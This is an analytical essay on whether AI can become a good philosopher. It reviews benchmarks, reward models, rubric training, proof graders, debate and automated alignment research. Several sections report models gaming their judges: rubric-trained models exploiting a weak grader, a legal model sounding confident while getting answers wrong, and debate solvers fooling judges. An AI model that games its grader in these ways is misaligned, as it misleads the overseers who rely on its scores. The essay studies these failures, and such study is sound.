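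One of the arguments tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The "ought" comes in with the second premise, which implies that Dahlia is right about what people ought to do. The first premise contains the word "ought", but you can accept that Dahlia has this belief even if you think nobody has any moral obligations.

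Three experts rated the strength of the objection at 0, 0 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4, a leading model from mid-2025, rated it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Models avoided some of these mistakes when the prompt included worked examples, so part of the problem was disposition rather than capability.

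More capable models generally did better on the test, but turning on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, usually didn't help. Long reasoning is one of the main things RLVR teaches, so this result supports P3, at least for the models of 2025.

In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined a larger version of this test with two others:

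- Judging arguments (60% of the index) measures how well a model's ratings correlate with the experts'. Epoch AI gives the estimated ceiling as about 85 out of 100, because the experts don't fully agree with each other.
- Consistency (20%) checks, for example, that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.
- Decision theory (20%) consists of 407 multiple-choice questions with right answers. A model that guesses gets 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI.

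The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the ceiling for judging arguments in about a year.

This steady rise is some evidence against P3, because it began at about the time developers adopted RLVR. But practice at mathematics and code may not have caused it, since developers also improved the rest of their training over the same period. Philosophical skill also doesn't always rise with general ability. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other tests, but it scored below Opus 5 on this one.

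The index has a narrow basis because one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments. A model that reached the ceiling would match the judgments of this small group of experts, including any mistakes they share. The index also doesn't yet measure how well a model comes up with its own arguments.

Models have done best on the questions with definite answers. Fable 5 got 98% of the scored decision theory questions right, so it knows very well how to reason about cases like Newcomb's problem. The score doesn't cover which theory to follow, because the 130 questions about attitudes have no agreed answers and aren't counted.

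Models tend to give the same answers to those disputed questions. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that the major models of early 2026 took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and answered one-third in the Sleeping Beauty problem. They also chose to smoke in the Smoking Lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but the same condition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. On the usual reading, evidential decision theory rules out smoking and causal decision theory requires taking both boxes, so the models' answers together fit neither theory.

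Their answers fit functional decision theory, which tells you to choose as if you were deciding for every copy or accurate prediction of your reasoning. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory was best, each chose it 100 times out of 100.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if different AIs converged on an answer, that would be a sign they were getting at the truth. The sign is weak here because these models learned from much the same text, including LessWrong, where functional decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, is popular. Philosophers lean towards taking both boxes. The models may have seen something most philosophers missed, or they may have absorbed the views common on LessWrong, and we would expect them to agree with each other either way.

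### What philosophers report

Philosophers have been trying out language models for several years, and their verdicts go out of date quickly. In 2023, Schwitzgebel and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and experts on Dennett had difficulty telling its answers from his. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, take this as evidence that AI can already imitate analytic philosophers passably. But a model could sound like Dennett without being able to improve on his arguments.

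In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Noichl reported informal tests of Claude Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The models had trouble applying a familiar form of argument to an unfamiliar subject and sticking to one coherent point. When he had them debate each other, they mostly repeated commonplaces. He found GPT-4o more useful for organising what philosophers had already written, and used it to extract 6,059 distinct positions from 1,025 papers.

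Noichl cited the models' inability to reliably tell him which European countries start with Q as an example of how odd their abilities were. A few weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and when he gave it his essay to proofread, it pointed out that there are no such countries. He still thought his argument held. All four of the models he had tested came before the spread of RLVR, so repeating his tests on current models would be an easy way to get a rough indication of how much has changed.

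By February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill was much more enthusiastic, telling Rob Wiblin in an interview that ChatGPT Pro had enormously improved his work on formal philosophy. He was developing a theory on which extra copies of the same kind of life add less and less value, and the model helped him with mathematics beyond his training. This was a real contribution to philosophy, but mathematics is the part of the work that is easiest to check.

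Some philosophers don't want AI's help at all. Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (August 2026) argues that philosophy will never produce an agreed set of truths and is closer to literature than to science. He thinks a philosopher's own voice and conversations with colleagues are part of the point, and that software that can't feel or care about anything can't understand subjects like beauty and obligation. He doesn't base this on tests of any particular model, so better AI essays presumably wouldn't change his mind. If he is right about what philosophy is for, AI could write excellent arguments and still not automate it. But some people would still need a way to tell whether an AI's moral advice is sound.

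In reply to Kaufman, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophers do accumulate results, in the form of knowledge about which arguments fail and why. Much of this work is trying different objections against different versions of a theory, and he expects AI to become very good at it, perhaps better than any human. An AI could try far more combinations than a person, but it would also have to recognise which objections succeed. Opus 4 got this wrong about Aunt Dahlia, and in August 2026 even the best models were still well short of the experts at it.

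## Building substitutes for a checker: judges, rubrics and debate

Developers already train models on work that no program can mark right or wrong, using scores from people or other models. P4 is the premise that no such scoring will be good enough in time to make AI a good philosopher. This isn't obviously true, because when Yin and colleagues trained a small model to raise a preference score, it learned some mathematics as well as conversation.

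A score for a paper on Newcomb's problem might measure whether the paper recommends the rational choice. It might instead measure skill, such as valid arguments and good replies to objections, or merely how closely the paper resembles others that graders like. A skilful paper can still reach the wrong conclusion, and graders may be impressed by a paper that argues badly.

### Scores learned from preferences

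In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a preference reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its scores usually predict those choices by this formula:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them, and one that scores three points higher should win about 95%. Once trained, the network can score millions of answers that nobody has read.

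If philosophers made the comparisons, the network would learn what those philosophers like. That would include skill, but also a certain length and tone, and perhaps the conclusions they already hold. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for the scores of a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output), and it fits learned preferences too:

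score = true quality + bias + noise

Early in training, a model can usually raise its score by writing better answers. Once its answers become hard to improve, it is often easier to exploit the bias, for example by sounding more confident. The score then keeps rising while quality stops improving and eventually falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in 2023. *The Veto Variable* (2026) warns that their result may not carry over exactly to real systems, because they used a second, fixed reward model instead of people to measure quality. Developers can retrain the reward model on new human comparisons, but each round helps less than the last, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

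*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning against an imperfect score. On 320 test questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, and a measure of how confident and lawyerly they sounded rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The researchers could detect the errors because the questions had known answers. A philosophy model might get worse in the same way, while using more references and technical terms, and researchers would have no answer key to check it against.

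*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a judge's accuracy on the very best answers matters more than its average accuracy, because training pushes the model towards those answers. This is a problem for philosophy, because most lecturers can tell a confused essay from a competent one but find it much harder to choose between two excellent papers with opposite conclusions.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of separate criteria for grading an open-ended answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a different rubric for each question, with 7 to 20 criteria. In one version of their method, a model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

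reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. If a rubric has one of each, an answer that only meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This version did slightly better overall.

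The researchers tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. There is no single right reply to a worried patient, so HealthBench tests training without an answer key. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of the conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training | Score on the test conversations |
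|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives an overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but the test also used rubrics, so it favoured models trained to satisfy them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, a separate model trained with rubrics scored only 7% higher in relative terms than one trained on overall marks.

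The best rubrics also depended on someone having already written a good answer. Training on a philosopher's rubric for Newcomb's problem would probably produce more thorough papers, but like any essay checklist, the rubric would do little to reward an original argument.

### What happens when training continues

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined how rubric training goes wrong. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions in medicine and science, one with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which were not used in the training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

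Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the model's apparent learning was in getting the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to mark criteria as met. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

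With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that weren't in the answer, or accepted something merely because it was on roughly the right topic.

When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained against the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of questions. When the researchers removed the rubrics and asked the panel only which answer was better, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

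The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way it could mislead. A philosophy model trained like this might mention every known objection to its view without answering any of them well. The panel consisted of models too, so it may share some of the judges' errors. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

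Using several judges helps. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a group of them during training and includes their disagreement in the training signal. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that groups of reward models reduce over-optimisation without removing it. Developers can at least watch for over-optimisation by comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 steps. A widening gap is a warning, though a constant one might only mean that one judge is more generous. To use this method for philosophy, developers would need a stronger judge of philosophy than the one they were training against.

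### Rewarding the path to a known answer

Developers can also do without a judge if they have a good reference answer to each question. The model writes out its reasoning, and the training program measures how probable the reference answer becomes after that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable gets a higher reward.

The obvious reward is the probability of the whole reference answer, but this fails for anything long. Suppose an answer has 500 words and the model gives each correct next word a probability of 80%. The probability of the whole answer is 0.8^500, or about 10^−48. If better reasoning raises 80% to 81%, the result is still practically zero. The logarithm is much more useful:

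500 × ln(0.80) ≈ −111.6

500 × ln(0.81) ≈ −105.4

The improvement is now about six points, which is easy to detect. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the individual words or word fragments instead, so one unlikely synonym doesn't ruin the score.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on mathematics problems with short answers and on two kinds of long task that had no verifier, general instructions and written proofs. On the mathematics problems, the logarithmic reward worked at least as well as checking the final answer. On the long tasks, the model learned almost nothing from plain probability. The logarithmic reward did about as well there as ordinary imitation of the reference answers, but the model's reasoning shrank to very little and stayed that way, so it had in effect gone back to imitation.

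In philosophy, this method would reward resemblance to an existing paper. A model trained on Newcomb's problem would learn to reason towards whichever famous defence was used as the reference, whether it argued for taking one box or both. A better argument would get no extra reward unless it happened to make the reference text more probable.

### Models that check proofs

Mathematics provides the best evidence that a model judge can work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker like Lean can't read. They first trained a separate model, the grader, on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The closer the grader's score was to the mathematicians' score, the more reward it received.

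This meant a grader could still cheat by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing the reason. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, again starting from experts' judgements. The average quality of the grader's reports, as measured by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then trained the proof writer against the grader. The writer also had to assess its own proof, because at first it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward was

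reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × score of the self-assessment

A worthless proof could earn 0.24 if it came with an accurate account of its faults, but zero if it came with a claim to be perfect. In the last two rounds, models graded all the new proofs, and in spot checks their grades agreed well with experts'. The finished system, using a great deal of computing power, was tested on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Mathematicians graded its proofs and gave it 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

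A model can also check a proof many times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. If each check independently has a 30% chance of detecting a given flaw, at least one will detect it about 94% of the time. But if each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 2% of the time, the eight together reject about 15% of sound proofs. In philosophy this rule would reject nearly everything, because some competent reader has a serious objection to almost any interesting argument.

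Models are also poor at noticing their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. Lu and colleagues found that models accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own.

### Could philosophers supply the grades?

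DeepSeek's method needs experts who agree about which arguments are good. Cooper and colleagues measured this kind of agreement on 52 objections from their collection of philosophical objections. Up to six people rated them without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They were supposed to change a rating only because of a reason, not just because others disagreed. On an error scale where zero is perfect agreement, each person's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their last ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, then the best model, differed by 0.169. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one objection although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

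This is good evidence against the strongest form of P4, that people can't score philosophy consistently at all. At ten minutes each, all 1,458 ratings in the collection would take only about 240 hours, and a grader trained on them could then score far more arguments than any person could read.

But the raters acknowledge that a different group might have produced different results. When an argument rested on an intuition about an imaginary case, their ratings depended partly on whether they shared the intuition. The long objections that the researchers wrote themselves are also almost always strong, so a grader trained on the collection could do well by recognising the researchers' style instead of judging the objections.

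### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. A judge working alone might miss a flaw but recognise it once an opponent points it out.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model both solved mathematics problems and criticised solutions. A weaker model read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

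Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell after a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training against the answer key itself reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Peak accuracy improves only slightly, but it matters more that accuracy stays at its peak as training continues, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, an extra round of debate made up for it.

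The critic was also limited to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer criticism. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless they are restricted. A 150-word limit would be a serious handicap in philosophy, where an objection to a subtle argument can take pages.

Debate has also helped without any training. *VeRA* (2026) reports a test on 195 proposed answers to 58 problems, in which a single model acting as judge accepted about 25 wrong answers and a debate accepted three. The debate used up to 25 times as many model calls, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

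Debate helps people too, though less than one might hope. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Hearing only one adviser, who might be arguing for either statement, didn't help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

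*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that debate works only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of simply believing them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues mathematically that even slight unreliability in the judge can disproportionately harm what a model learns.

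In philosophy, a judge could check whether one side had misquoted the other or contradicted itself, so debate would reward skill up to a point. But after two debaters have removed all such mistakes from their cases for taking one box or two in Newcomb's problem, the judge still has to decide which premises to accept, so the winner is whoever appeals more to that judge. Debaters might also learn to write long arguments containing a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can find. Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere.

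### The ladder

All of these methods become harder to trust once models are better philosophers than the people who set the standards. Bentham's Bulldog proposes getting past this point in steps. Human philosophers grade a first generation of models, and developers use the grades to produce models somewhat better than the philosophers. Those models grade the next generation, and so on. The graders grade the quality of the reasoning and try not to reward agreement with their own views.

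The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. This is plausible, since many readers can see that Derek Parfit was an outstanding moral philosopher though few could have written his books. If each generation of models can also recognise better philosophy than it can write, the process can continue with the next generation.

Small errors add up, however. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of preserving sound standards, the steps are independent, and nobody corrects a failure. The chance that the standards survive ten steps is

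0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

To have a 90% chance of completing all ten steps, each step would need to be about 99% reliable. If people instead caught and repaired half of the failures, the chance would rise to about 78%.

Real steps wouldn't be independent. If the only danger were a single bias among the first philosophers, such as a taste for elegant theories, later steps would pass it on without adding new risks, and the chance would stay at 95%. But each generation would train for a long time against the judgement of the one before, as Mahmoud's models did, so the danger might grow at every step as models became better at persuasion.

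In DeepSeek's proof system, models successfully took over the grading from mathematicians, but mathematicians could still inspect the final results and agree about them. Developers could test a philosophical grader by secretly putting a known fallacy into a good paper, or by having it grade mathematical proofs too. These tests would catch a grader that had become careless, but not one whose standards had drifted on questions where people don't know what a mistake looks like.

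Bentham's Bulldog also raises the possibility that the ideal Kantian, who derives duties from principles of reason, is exactly as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare. The ladder could then produce brilliant philosophers who never agree. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is far from obvious, because enough competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true, and philosophy may be similar. But biologists also had fossils and breeding experiments, so competence alone didn't convince them.

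### When models agree

One way to test the ladder is to build several and see whether they lead to the same answers. If they do, how much that proves depends on why the models agree.

Suppose each model has a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If three models reach their answers independently and all agree, they are right about 93% of the time:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

Now suppose that half of the time all the models simply repeat an answer from their shared training text, which is also right 70% of the time. Three models that agree are then right only about 76% of the time. With ten models that agree, the figure falls to about 71%, because ten independent models would hardly ever be unanimous, so models that do all agree are almost certainly repeating the shared answer.

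Real models are somewhere between these extremes. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, which is why their agreement about Newcomb's problem proved little. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the models had learned from different philosophical traditions, or if they converged on a view that was rare in their training text and they could explain what was wrong with the popular one.

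Rewarding models for agreeing would spoil the test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that after long training towards the majority answer, the reward can stop tracking accuracy and the model can end up producing stock replies. Discussion between models is risky too. When Carro and colleagues had similar model judges deliberate, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

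### Carlsmith and Dai

Carlsmith thinks developers can make real progress with tools like these. They can collect examples of excellent human philosophy, preferably from people applying a concept to a new situation as it arises, and train related skills such as logic and forecasting. Expert graders can recognise reasoning they couldn't have produced. Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone, might take evaluation beyond the best human level. Researchers can also let models reflect on their own ethical views in a contained setting and see what views they reach, and can examine a model's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

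He is optimistic partly because he thinks these tools don't have to make AI's philosophy perfect, as long as its mistakes don't set us permanently on the wrong path. People already live with many wrong answers to philosophical questions. He would first build AI that follows instructions and doesn't act against us, and that AI could help find better ways to evaluate philosophy. He thinks manipulation is a more urgent problem, since any advanced AI that helps with this work could already be influencing the people who use it.

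Dai replies that human feedback is slow and expensive, and that there is nothing trustworthy to check it against to show when the humans are wrong. He doubts that human evaluations are safe when an AI far more capable than us is optimising against them. He finds the public results of scalable oversight underwhelming so far and expects it to face special difficulties in philosophy. A model might also seem philosophically competent while lacking something important, and by the time people noticed, it could be too late to stop.

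Mahmoud's experiment supports Dai's worry about optimisation, and even suggests that he understates it. The model that learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini had only 7 billion parameters, so it didn't need superhuman ability. Kenton's experiment supports Carlsmith, because a critic kept a judge reliable even as the model being judged became better than the judge at mathematics. But both experiments used subjects in which somebody could eventually find out that a judge was wrong.

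P4 is therefore much more convincing as a claim about truth than as a claim about skill. Cooper's raters agreed well enough to train a useful grader of arguments, and such a grader could make models considerably better at philosophy. But developers can't use any of these methods to find out whether the graders' shared assumptions are true. They could at least test for the danger Dai describes by training a model to write philosophy papers that a model judge scores highly, then having philosophers outside the project blindly compare papers from early and late in training. If the judge's scores rose while the philosophers increasingly preferred the early papers, the model would have learned to raise its scores without writing better philosophy.

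## What the gap would mean for safety

C2 is the conclusion that the gap between AI's engineering and philosophical abilities is dangerous. It depends on P5, the premise that people will need good philosophical and strategic judgement by the time AI has automated engineering. Most of the decisions P5 refers to are in the future, but AI safety research already needs both engineering skill and philosophical judgement. Researchers can count how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, but not how often a plan for controlling far more capable models would work, because those models don't exist yet.

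### Failures that a benchmark can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI on safety research whose results can be scored. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and jailbreaks (harmful answers to disguised requests). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again.

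On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests of the same failure. A method that scores 40% on two tests and 5% on a third gets 20% overall, and one that scores zero on the third gets zero overall. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing the model's behaviour on only one test.

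For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and for all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents. They could revise their methods after seeing results, while the people submitted an idea only once. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so being able to try 150 methods is a real advantage. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

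In another experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

So part of safety research has a verifier, and AI is already good at that part. But people supplied the verifier by deciding what counts as deception and building tests for it. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. Feedback may also become slower, because some failures may appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days. If each of the 150 attempts took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need 90 days to make them. The researchers worry that, for this reason, alignment, which means getting AI to behave as people intend,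 may improve more slowly than capability.

### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers have to decide which projects are worth doing before they run any experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that choice the way experienced researchers do. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher scored proposals alone, discussed disagreements with a partner, then revised the scores. The test consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

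Other researchers, who hadn't taken part in that discussion, preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. With so few pairs, the standard error of the model's score is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 points, so the 95% range runs from about 50% to 70%. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would reach 60% nearly half the time. What suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky is that it improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer.

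The gap between the model and the researchers is about two and a half standard errors if the two figures are independent, so it is probably real. But the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula implies. The other 18 models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better or worse than guessing.

A model can agree with experts and still be wrong about which project will succeed. If the researchers share a mistaken view about which methods are promising, a model that rates those methods correctly will lose points. The researchers also agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only the clearest cases. Most ordinary pairs of proposals had no reliable expert opinion for a model to match.

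In the recorded discussions, about 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new models. Experiments might settle those. Another 21% came from giving different weights to a project's importance, novelty and chance of success, which no experiment would settle. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal.

Some of the models' errors also had a simple cause. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to judge a proposal by how well it answered the question that prompted it, but the models did so anyway. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. A small fix like this may close part of the gap without improving the models' judgement.

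AI does much better where an experiment can score the choice. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight machine learning problems and had them design one experiment after another, while a separate AI wrote the code. The score was how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert on each problem. The experts needed about 2.3 times as much computing as the top model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs.

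The two studies aren't a controlled comparison, because Opus 5.5 wasn't among the 19 models in the August test and Sherburn's models could correct themselves as results came in. But they fit the argument well. AI was better than experts at choosing experiments when the results showed whether it had chosen well, but hardly better than guessing at choosing projects without that feedback.

### The conceptual part of alignment

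Carlsmith thinks that alignment may need a lot of conceptual research, such as developing arguments that a new system is safe to release. The need for this work could slow progress in safety more than progress in capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conceptual work takes 40% of the time in safety research and 10% in research that makes models more capable. If AI did everything else instantly but gave no help with conceptual work, safety research would go 2.5 times as fast and capability research ten times as fast.

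Unreliable help could be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which warns that automated researchers can be dangerous on work that is hard to supervise, because people's flawed judgement makes them miss errors. An agent that fails to reduce sycophancy gets a low score, but people may approve an agent's subtly bad argument for releasing a model.

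Carlsmith suggested a possible solution in an earlier essay on automating alignment research. If AI automates the experimental part first, it could rapidly improve the tools that people use to evaluate the conceptual part. For example, it might find better ways to inspect a model's reasoning, or to predict how training will affect its behaviour in new situations. Chen's results make automating the experimental part first look realistic, but the improvement in tools is still a hope. That improvement matters a great deal because people may have to rely on conceptual arguments about safety before the tools are good enough to test them.

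### Dai's five ways out

For Dai, the danger goes well beyond safety research. His argument from philosophical difficulty starts from the claim that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions. He then lists the ways he knows of in which this could happen:

1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI.
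3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or from simulations of people.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
5. AI obeys its users, enough of them care about philosophy to get it right eventually, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

He argues that competition, failures of cooperation and people's own weaknesses make it likely that something would go wrong on any of these routes. Only one has to work, though, so failure isn't certain. If each had an independent 20% chance, at least one would succeed about 67% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the chances aren't independent, since fierce competition between companies or countries would damage most of the routes at once.

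The commenter Shmi objected that lists like this often show only a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had never claimed the list was complete, but that when people work on a problem for a long time and every approach looks hard, the problem probably is hard. Shmi agreed, citing gravity, which physicists have failed for decades to fit into quantum theory. But Shmi also mentioned quantum electrodynamics, which makes extraordinarily accurate predictions even though its mathematics has never been made fully consistent. AI safety might likewise succeed without anyone solving the underlying philosophical problems.

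### How much a philosophical mistake costs

In another early reply, a commenter called William_S asked whether people need to solve these problems fully or just well enough. The best possible future might depend on answers that take a million years to find, while a pretty good one might need very little philosophy. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of getting lucky this way, but thought it unwise to rely on it.

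Dai and William_S disagreed partly about what counts as a loss. Dai had written about the possibility that our descendants could influence universes much bigger or richer than ours. If they can, but never work out that they should, he thinks most of what they could have achieved is lost. William_S would still call that future pretty good if our descendants lived happy lives. He accepted that the problem deserves more effort, but not that the future is doomed without enormous progress in philosophy. His position is reasonable for anyone who doubts that we should base present policy on other universes.

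Carlsmith worries mainly about mistakes that set people permanently on the wrong path. He suggests that unclear cases also tend to matter less. For example, if nobody can say whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, whatever makes the case unclear may also make the pattern less valuable than an ordinary living thing.

This is less reassuring about AI that might be able to suffer. Such an AI would also be an unclear case, but developers can run millions of copies of a model, so even a small chance that they suffer could matter a great deal.

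The case for waiting is much stronger when a decision is permanent. Suppose a permanent decision is worth 100 if it is right and −100 if it is wrong, and people have a 70% chance of getting it right today. Its expected value is 40. If fifty more years of thought would raise the chance to 90%, the expected value would be 80, so people should wait unless the delay would lose them more than 40. Suppose instead that they could notice a wrong decision and correct it, losing only 20 in the process. The expected value would then be 94 if they acted today and 98 if they waited, so they should act today if the delay would lose them more than 4.

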